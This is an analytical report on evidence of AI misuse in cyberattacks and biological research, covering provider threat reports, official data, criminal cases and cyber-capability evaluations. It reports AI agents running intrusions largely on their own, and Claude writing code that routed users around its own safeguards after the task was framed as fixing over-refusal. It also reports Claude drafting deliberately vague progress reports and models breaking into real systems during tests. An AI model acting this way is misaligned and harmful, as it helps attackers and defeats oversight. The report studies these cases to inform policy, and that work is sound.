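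*Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* reported scepticism about the announcement. One difficulty is that hacking work has no standard unit, so the 80 to 90% figure could be very different depending on whether one counts commands, hours or decisions. An AI agent might send thousands of routine requests while a person makes the three choices that determine whether the attack succeeds. The figure also doesn't measure uplift, because a state-sponsored group presumably could have done much of the same work in other ways.

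By September 2026 Anthropic had more cases like this, including some that didn't involve governments. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic believes that campaigns on this scale would previously have needed teams of skilled people. This judgement is reasonable, coming from people who saw the logs, but it is counterfactual.

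Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins in its report, a person directed every step. The company also says it published its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. If each report since March 2025 contains more autonomous attacks than the one before, this may be partly because investigators found autonomy novel. The reports show that such attacks happen and that different kinds of attackers can carry them out, but they don't show how fast the number of attacks is growing.

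The CSIS article is more sceptical. It argues that AI mostly makes existing methods faster, cheaper and easier to use, and that moderately skilled groups benefit most because they can recognise and fix a model's mistakes. It cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. Most of those attacks used familiar methods. The term also describes the attackers rather than the attacks, so the total might include attacks made without AI by a group that once used a chatbot to write an email.

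CSIS presents the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 as a typical case. One capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers and develop ways into them faster, but directed every stage personally. CSIS describes attacks run by AI alone as still "largely aspirational".

This last part has aged badly. CSIS was writing in the months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and the September report describes several unconnected groups whose AI agents ran for hours or days with minimal supervision. CSIS also said that AI was not producing attacks on previously unknown software flaws at scale. Anthropic has since described a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, whose automated search turned up more than a dozen possible flaws of this kind in one month. (These were possible findings, and the group may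 not have been able to use all of them.)

The main argument holds up better. Anthropic agrees that "the attacks themselves are familiar" and that no operation in its report depended on a technique defenders had never seen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Verizon tested the idea by counting the known malicious programs that already used each technique people had asked Claude about. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one known program or none.

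Verizon's test could find rare techniques but not new ones, because the MITRE catalogue lists only known techniques. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack by itself or changes its plan along the way. An analyst could break the GTG-1002 campaign into 30 familiar techniques and conclude that nothing had changed, because the list would omit the agent's autonomy.

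Old methods can become much more dangerous when attackers can use them against many more targets. Anthropic says that lower costs now let attackers go after victims who were not worth the effort before. Expected harm could therefore have grown a lot without any new kind of attack, which supports the explanation that cyber misuse rose on the policy agenda because of the danger it poses.

Defenders already know how to detect an attack that uses familiar methods, but it can look the same whether AI or a person carries it out. CSIS adds that AI can hide the language and coding habits that analysts use to recognise particular groups. Defenders may therefore see that a break-in happened without being sure who was responsible or whether they used AI.

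### The attacks of autumn 2026

Official figures from late 2026 are a useful check because they do not depend on one AI company's records. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, including over a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws. Three weeks later, in an apparent contradiction, the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

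Both statements could be correct. Some attackers may have switched to AI for break-ins they would have tried anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise without much change in the total. Victims also report incidents late, so an agency may know much more at the end of November than it did when it prepared its annual report. Still, it is hard to say how big a change the NCSC meant by "a marked rise", because the phrase gives no number.

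The NCSC had some basis for saying that AI was involved. Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages that let AI agents run security tests and that attackers can turn on real targets. The NCSC said that one of these, Artex, was getting the most attention. Recognising a known attack package is better evidence of AI use than tidy comments in a program. But the NCSC also said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers only capabilities they could typically get elsewhere, which is close to what CSIS had argued.

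Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is an increase from fewer than 7 a day to about 52. AI may have played a part in many of the breaches, but the regulator counts breaches, not uses of AI, so the figure alone cannot show how much of the increase is due to AI.

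The 830 reports could also come from far fewer attacks. When criminals break into a company that stores data for others, each of its customers may have a breach to report. In one case in Anthropic's report, a ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a single software provider. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party. If something similar happened in Japan, a few attacks could account for much of the jump.

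On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. American, British and Japanese authorities all described problems within the same few months, which makes it less likely that the rise was only a product of one company's publicity. Their accounts are not completely independent, however, because Britain and the United States share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The alliance had also warned in June that AI would transform cyberattacks within months, and people who expect AI attacks may be quicker to label an attack as one.

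The most expensive incident of the autumn shows that AI misuse can be hard to label. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigators described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance and not the attackers, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

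Whether this theft was AI cyber misuse depends on how strictly one reads the term. The thieves used an AI system to steal, so the theft seems to fit. But if Segal is right, AI gave them another piece of the victim's software to attack, rather than making them more capable as it did the French-speaking activist. Including the theft would greatly change any total in dollars, since it could outweigh hundreds of ordinary cases. A politician who cites the $6.3 billion as damage done by hackers with AI would be describing a real and very visible event, but probably drawing the wrong lesson from it.

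### Who finds the cases

An obvious weakness of provider reports is that the provider decides what goes into them. Anthropic says that it shares its findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", and it decides what is relevant. It also has a commercial interest in what it discloses. Its September report states that, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. This information is useful, but it also serves as advertising for the company. Security companies have similar interests. Microsoft and ReliaQuest both follow their accounts of the hotel attacks with advice on using their own products to detect such attacks.

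An AI company's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its choice of cases, and the strength of phrases like "fundamental shift", than to doubt that the attacks took place. Such a company gains little from disclosing that spies and extortionists use its product, and it takes some risk by publishing details that victims and competitors can contradict. In the hotel case, ReliaQuest described the attacks without mentioning any use of AI by the attackers, so it can't have invented them to make AI look powerful.

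Attackers can also make the record misleading without meaning to. The French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys for a month. These are codes that let software use an AI model at the owner's expense, and Anthropic notes that the activity then appears to come from the key's owner. Some ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to their victims' keys after breaking in. Another group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. The number of suspicious accounts is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers, and some of the account holders are themselves victims.

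Better detection also increases the number of recorded cases. Anthropic used what it learned from the 832 accounts to improve the systems that detect high-risk users. These systems should find more such users from now on, even if the actual number has not grown. Running the new systems on the previous year's records could make the two years' counts comparable.

The spread of open-weight models, however, could make misuse less visible to AI companies. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. If enough attackers switch to running open models themselves, AI companies could ban fewer accounts even as hospitals and other companies report more break-ins. An official who relied on the AI companies' reports would then think the problem was getting better.

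## Case records of biological misuse, and why they are thin

People have rarely used biological weapons. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay based on interviews with experienced laboratory scientists, Abi Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. Four other incidents on Olvera's list killed nobody: a Salmonella attack meant to influence a local election, a release of fruit flies to damage Californian crops, and two attempts to send ricin, a plant toxin, by letter.

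Counting plots gives a much higher figure. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian defence institute that found more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin alone since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the people behind them generally made crude, impure toxin. The count for the same few decades can therefore be 1 or more than 40, depending on whether one wants to know about deaths or attempts.

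One fatal attack in roughly 40 years gives an estimated rate of about 0.025 a year. In the Poisson model, the 95% upper bound after one event in *T* years is about 4.7/*T* (3/*T* after none), which here means one fatal attack every eight or nine years. That is a much tighter limit than the few years of capable chatbots can provide. But nearly all of those 40 years came before the chatbots, so the figure is better as a starting point than as a forecast. It also assumes that no fatal attack went unrecognised, and Olvera's examples look mostly American, so there may be others elsewhere.

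Three of the five incidents on the list involved letters, perhaps because attacks by letter are easier to notice and investigate. A letter gives investigators an envelope, a postmark and a substance to test, and the person who opens it has reason to call the police. Somebody who wanted to go unnoticed would choose another method, so lists like this one probably over-represent attackers who wanted their victims to know they had been attacked.

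### Biopreparat

None of these counts includes weapons programmes, which can run for decades without an attack. The standard example is Biopreparat, a Soviet programme whose purpose was unknown to most of its scientists. Anthropic notes that Ken Alibek, a microbiologist who became its first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only after promotion into an inner circle.

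Biopreparat had thousands of employees who could have talked, published or left, but it kept its programme hidden by telling most of them very little. An inspector could have interviewed a hundred of its scientists and heard only honest but misleading answers.

Biopreparat was a state programme in a closed country, so it doesn't show that a terrorist group could hide an effort of similar size. It was also eventually discovered, and historians can't study programmes that remain hidden. Still, it shows that a large biological weapons programme would not necessarily be noticed by the people working in it.

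Andrew Weber, an assistant secretary of defence under President Obama, told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons. Weber may well have information that outsiders don't, but readers of the article can't check his claim.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic published five biological cases in September 2026 and knew of no earlier disclosure of this kind by a private company. All five involved working scientists who reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In the table, a "classifier" is a program that screens conversations for dangerous biology.

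| Who | Kind of research | What Anthropic blocked, and what it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists with civilian and military ties, using a platform built to get around regional blocks | Changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it more harmful | The classifier blocked a grant application. Claude later helped edit related research documents. |
| A researcher with a credible institutional background | How a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers kept the work off stronger models. Two weaker ones helped for weeks with planning, analysis and writing. |
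| One customer of a reseller, applying for money for a state-associated laboratory | How viruses in the smallpox family evade immunity | Nothing. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom components, and software to improve on them, with medical aims | Very little |
| A researcher working for a national programme | Redesigning toxins by computer, mostly with medical aims | Very little. Claude also helped write progress reports that were vague on purpose. |

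In most of these cases Claude did much of what the researchers asked, although headlines reported that Anthropic had "blocked" the work. Anthropic says this was intentional for the venoms and toxins. Its classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It can't distinguish an expert designing a new painkiller from one designing a new poison.

The bans didn't always last either. The platform in the chikungunya case was back within days. Its developer then set it up to route biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the job as fixing excessive refusals. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, called the detection and disruption of the cases the most encouraging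 part of the report, but the platform's quick return makes it less encouraging.

Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it didn't have to decide whether they were making weapons. The published evidence isn't enough to tell. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country might still have an account.

Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that in the chikungunya case "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". But Weber, who read the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, and Stiefel wrote that there was now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse it. Both claims depend on an intent that Anthropic says it couldn't establish.

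There is some evidence of concealment. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague, and the chikungunya papers described changes to the virus as losses of function, although the original proposal was about gaining functions. These are reasons to worry, but a scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, and many governments expect researchers to be discreet about state projects. Concealment is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would be if the same scientists could have used Claude openly.

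Five cases chosen for being notable can't show what is typical. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The review is more useful than another alarming case because it gives some idea of how much of this work is harmless.

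Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 were worrying, though. Multiplying 35 by 12 wouldn't give a yearly total, because a research project can easily last more than a month. The search also left out lone extremists and scientists in friendly countries, so it provides little evidence about either. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, but says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

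Outsiders can check almost none of this. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes one X user who complained, fairly, that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified". Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, the specific agents and the research techniques, though it did name chikungunya and the broad groups to which some of the other viruses belong. For the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, Microsoft published web addresses that anyone with server logs could look for, but Anthropic published nothing comparable for the biological cases.

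Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also read the report in advance and said it gave real-world support to existing fears. Volz doesn't say that Monarez or Weber saw the underlying conversations, so their comments are expert opinions on Anthropic's account, not a check of it. Anthropic had a decent reason for secrecy, since naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could put them in danger. But this means that when a company is less certain about a case, it can responsibly publish less for others to judge it by.

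### What OpenAI knew

Seven weeks before Anthropic's report, outsiders learned that OpenAI also had relevant records. A Wall Street Journal investigation of 25 July 2026 found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT for help with biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, so this wasn't a company disclosure like Anthropic's.

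OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons. Pearl (2026) adds in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It says it refers requests to the police when it believes there is a credible real-world danger.

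The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding worrying answers. People inside the company could therefore have been arguing over real conversations for about a year while people outside saw nothing. If the visibility explanation is right, biology would be expected to lose attention in this way, because hardly anyone with political power can see the evidence that exists.

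Even so, "hundreds" is hard to interpret. ChatGPT has a huge number of users, and some of them write thrillers, study toxicology or just want to see whether it will answer. Alexe tested a different chatbot by posing as a crime writer and asking how a virus might spread. A company employee reading that conversation would have had trouble telling Alexe from an attacker using the same excuse.

### Criminal cases

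Police have also found evidence of chatbot use in criminal investigations. In November 2025, the anti-terrorism squad in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men over an alleged plot to poison large numbers of people with ricin. The doctor had used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and sources, according to WaterISAC's *Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025). Because he also had search results and detailed instructions from a handler linked to Islamic State, it is unclear how much ChatGPT helped him.

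Days after the arrests, police were still trying to find out how pure the toxin was and what the men meant to do with it, according to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*. Alexe writes that investigators concluded the doctor had not managed to isolate ricin. India's National Investigation Agency charged all three men in May 2026, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026).

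In the other case, a domestic one, a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had given his estranged wife step-by-step help with a plan to poison him. Police are also investigating, according to The Patriot KEIB AM 1150's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). NewsFlix's *Oleander, Rizinus* (2026), an Austrian article, refers to a telltale search history and names oleander and ricin in its headline. The man's allegations are claims in a civil suit, and even if a court accepts them, few people would consider an attempt on one man's life biological terrorism.

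Both cases involve toxins, which don't spread from person to person. They are very different from the engineered pandemic that most worries AI policymakers, so they are weak evidence for or against that danger.

Chatbots also appear in bombing cases. A car bombing at Delhi's Red Fort killed 11 people, and Indian investigators allege that a man accused over it had used ChatGPT to research explosive devices, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026). The AI Incident Database also lists the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs as a case of alleged chatbot research. That bomb killed one person and damaged several city blocks, according to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025).

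Police search phones and laptops after an explosion, and may find a chat that nobody would otherwise have read, but a failed attempt to grow a biological agent at home triggers no search. AI's part in a biological plot therefore tends to come out only if the police already have another reason to investigate, as they did in Gujarat. There may also be more known AI-assisted bombings than biological plots simply because people who want to kill and have a chatbot to ask still mostly choose bombs.

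### Where a trace could appear

Someone who used AI to prepare a biological attack could leave evidence in chat logs, DNA orders, a laboratory, the release site and the resulting outbreak.

If anyone has a record of the chat, it is the AI company. Dual use makes these records hard to interpret, and sometimes there is no record. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of conversations. Businesses have ordinary reasons to want this, such as protecting trade secrets. A reseller's account can also mix many people's chats. The account behind the smallpox-family application carried tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers, so even a full record of the account wouldn't be a record of one person. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, no company has a record.

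Companies that make DNA to order know who bought what. Some check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but Transformer reported that in early 2026 no US rule required anyone to use such checks. A study in the journal *Science* found that AI tools could produce thousands of variants of dangerous sequences that some screening systems missed, though the researchers also suggested improvements, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Screening would not have helped in the ricin case because ricin comes from a plant.

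Colleagues, suppliers and export officials are best placed to notice misuse in a laboratory. Alexe lists the signs that intelligence agencies have traditionally looked for, such as unusual purchases, movements of trained people and suspicious activity at a site. A hospital or vaccine company can produce all of these through legitimate work. State laboratories can keep visitors out. The Hyderabad doctor allegedly worked in his home and his restaurant, where there were no colleagues to notice.

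The release of a biological agent may leave no record. By the time anyone falls ill, security cameras may have recorded over their footage, and even if it survived, no one would know which camera to check.

That leaves the outbreak. Doctors and public health laboratories would almost certainly notice a large one, but they might not recognise it as an attack. Anthropic notes that chikungunya circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. The problem dates back to at least 1763, when the British commander Jeffery Amherst wrote that his forces should try to infect Native Americans with smallpox using blankets. About a hundred died in Ohio Country that year, and Transformer notes that nobody knows how many of those deaths the plan caused and how many came from other outbreaks.

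Public health departments also need staff to investigate. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly 25% of the staff at the Department of Health and Human Services, which Transformer says greatly reduced the capacity of the CDC and other agencies. Cuts like these lower the chance of detecting an attack, which makes the record less reliable and could also make it look more reassuring.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has a 10% chance of being detected at each of the five places, independently of the others. Someone who goes all the way to an outbreak then has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of being caught, while someone who gives up after the chat has a 10% chance. The true percentages are unknown and surely differ from place to place, but whatever they are, abandoned attempts are the most likely to be missing from the record. Those are also the attempts needed to learn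 how many people wanted to do this and what stopped them.

### The case that there is little to see

A simpler explanation for the thin record is that hardly anyone tries. The practitioners Olvera interviewed say that biological weapons are hard to make and, just as importantly, work poorly as weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a virus, and can't easily vaccinate their own side without people noticing. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so Olvera argues that it hasn't yet much changed which methods attackers choose.

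Many people seem to have relevant training. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer reports, and attacks have stayed extremely rare as the number of graduates has grown. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit working on long-term risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism".

Training alone may not be enough, however. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey, of the research organisation RAND, started with about 100,000 academic biologists, removed those without the right skills or equipment, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. Counting the private sector could raise that by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and people in industry. He assumed that one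 in ten had the hardest specialist knowledge, that one in ten laboratories had the equipment, and that one person in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough. That left 40 to 70 people.

Without that last assumption, Montague's figure would be 4,000 to 7,000, which is fairly close to Sharkey's. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a person could work on a weapon in a shared laboratory for hundreds of days without anybody noticing. Olvera confirms that the two experts disagreed about whether colleagues would notice someone working at night, and also about how hard one of the technical steps is. So an estimate of how difficult the weapons are to make depends partly on whether others would notice the work.

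The argument that biological weapons are unattractive has some gaps. The Soviet Union evidently found them attractive enough to employ thousands of people. The military logic also only applies to an attacker who wants to control the result, not to one who simply wants as many deaths as possible. Olvera accepts that new kinds of attackers could appear and that automated laboratories could reduce the skill required. Experts also don't all agree about the difficulty, since participants in the CGSR workshop thought the technical barriers seemed low.

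The ricin record supports Olvera's side. Investigators have uncovered more than 40 plots and incidents, so detection isn't hopeless, at least for toxins. These plots generally failed because the toxin was crude. But ricin plotters are often amateurs, and those caught may be the least careful. A competent virologist at a state institute would be much harder to detect.

Researchers could do more to separate real rarity from poor detection:

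- **Search harder and see what turns up.** If AI companies repeated Anthropic's 30-day search across all their users, with the same definitions each time, and better searches kept finding serious new cases, then poor detection would be a large part of the story. If they kept finding the same few, real rarity would look more likely.
- **Test the detectors.** Authorised testers could place suspicious DNA orders or send planted requests to AI companies, then count how many anyone flagged. This would estimate the chance of detection directly, without waiting for a real attacker.
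- **Compare independent lists.** Suppose the police know of 10 attempts, AI companies know of 20, and 5 are on both lists. The companies found half of the attempts known to the police. If they also found half of all attempts, the total is about 40. The true total would be higher if the same careless people tend to end up on both lists.
- **Look at why plots ended.** Seized notes and trial records sometimes show whether a group considered biology and chose bombs, or tried biology and failed. A pile of such notes would support Olvera much better than an absence of attacks does.
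- **Keep track of late discoveries.** If defectors and archives regularly reveal efforts that nobody suspected at the time, the record for recent years is probably incomplete too.

On current evidence, both readings are probably right about different people. Lone attackers and small groups seem to be rare and mostly incompetent. For state programmes, Biopreparat and Anthropic's search both suggest that a lack of recorded cases is very weak evidence of a lack of activity. Olvera's argument weakens the visibility explanation, because officials who put hacking first may have judged correctly that few people were attempting biological attacks. But it mostly concerns the past, and applies less if AI makes such attacks easier.

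### Measures that would create traces

Policymakers don't have to accept a thin record. Several proposals would produce evidence before there are any victims, and some of them partly exist.

A company that screens DNA orders creates useful evidence even when it approves an order, as long as it keeps the details, because investigators can consult them later. Biden's 2023 executive order would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. Trump replaced that policy with one meant to cover other buyers as well, but the deadline for a new framework passed without one. In early 2026, when the American system still relied on companies to screen voluntarily, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening.

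Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything unusual before hospitals fill up. The CDC began a national wastewater programme in 2020, mainly to track known diseases such as COVID-19. Searching for unknown pathogens is harder, and so far groups such as SecureBio have done it mostly in pilot projects. A detection would give investigators a date and a place, but it couldn't identify who was responsible, and sequencing would miss a toxin or an attempt that never left the laboratory.

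AI companies already keep many conversations and review some of them. An Anthropic risk report lists offline monitoring and threat intelligence among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. Companies can't later review conversations from zero-retention services. Storing those conversations would mean keeping many honest customers' confidential work, so companies might record only that a warning was triggered. Alexe similarly suggests logging clusters of toxin-related questions and watching overall trends without reading everyone's transcripts.

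Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, and says other companies have taken similar steps. Weber also wants such programmes. They would link sensitive requests to a named person and institution, which a reseller's account or a random email address does not do. But they wouldn't reveal the purpose of the work. Many of Biopreparat's scientists could have passed an identity check and truthfully described their own experiments. Strict checks may also push users towards more permissive models, as happened with the chikungunya platform.

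AI companies share threat reports case by case. Anthropic told other AI companies and government authorities about the chikungunya platform, but OpenAI did not report the users it banned. Alexe proposes a regular channel through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group where technology companies already share information about extremists. The channel would help most with users who move between companies, since each company sees only part of their activity. A regulator or independent auditor could also read the original conversations in confidence and say publicly whether a company had described them fairly. That would answer the complaint that nobody can check the companies' descriptions, and it would not require naming any scientists.

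Biological misuse has no victim in its early stages to force a response, as the victim of a cyberattack usually does. Companies and governments would therefore need to agree in advance what evidence should lead to a phone call, an investigation or tighter access to a model. At present, companies use their own judgement. OpenAI reports what it considers a credible danger, and Anthropic shares information "where appropriate".

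Deciding what should trigger a report would be difficult, because most of the work that looks suspicious is legitimate. If Anthropic had reported every research effort in its 30-day search, the authorities would have received about 35 files from one company in a month, most of them on ordinary science.

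## Controlled tests of cyber ability

Researchers can test whether an AI system can hack without waiting for a real attack. They can build their own computer system, let the AI attack it and see whether it gets in. The simplest version is the capture-the-flag test, which researchers often adapt from competitions between human hackers.

A tester prepares a system with a known weakness and hides a string of characters, the "flag", where only someone who has exploited the weakness can read it. The AI model gets a command line, a network connection and a goal. It runs commands, reads the results and changes its approach until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it may process. A program then compares the answer with the flag, so the model can't pass by describing an attack that wouldn't work.

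Most of these tests cover one or two skills. A real attacker may have to explore a network, break into one machine, use what is on it to reach the next, and keep going for days. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing whether an AI can carry out a whole attack like this. Testers count how many steps the AI completes or check whether it reaches the final goal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

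### Why the tests are close to real attacks

A hacking test can use the same commands as a real attack, whereas biologists usually have to test with harmless substitutes. A command that copies a password file from a test machine will also copy it from a real machine with the same weakness. Some tests also use real products as targets; for example, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, runs its FrontierCyber benchmark on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws.

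Repeating a test is also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run on AISI's newest range. At that price, twelve runs cost about $2,000.

A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that OpenAI reports some capture-the-flag results over twelve attempts, while AISI reports the average for single attempts. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable. The twelve-attempt figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can fail eleven times undetected.

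The tests are legal because the testers own the machines or have permission to attack them, but the tests sometimes go wrong. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had models get into real systems during a test, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed login details. These accidents are rather good evidence that the skills carry over to real systems, at least badly protected ones.

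### Benchmarks that models outgrow

Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions, is now saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, essentially saturates it.

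AISI's capture-the-flag tasks have four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI also measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete at this success rate was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year.

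Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend, but AISI could not say by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The expert completion times are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

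Newer benchmarks also go out of date quickly. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on it but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned about the older ones from its training data.

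GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym, but ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws permit the required attack in the default setting. If the share is 65% and OpenAI used the default setting, the model succeeded on about two thirds of the flaws that permit the attack. An official who saw only the two headline scores could easily read too much into the 100% and too little into the 42.4%.

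### Attacking a whole network

AISI's range results for 2026 show how much changed between April and December:

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
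| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with one from about 26% to 88%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could therefore be luck. However, only the later version finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment and that no model had finished before. The early version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

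The first two ranges were easy targets in that they had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models.

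Zero Energy was a harder test. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, has separate areas for office work, management and research, and runs automated security software. It has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

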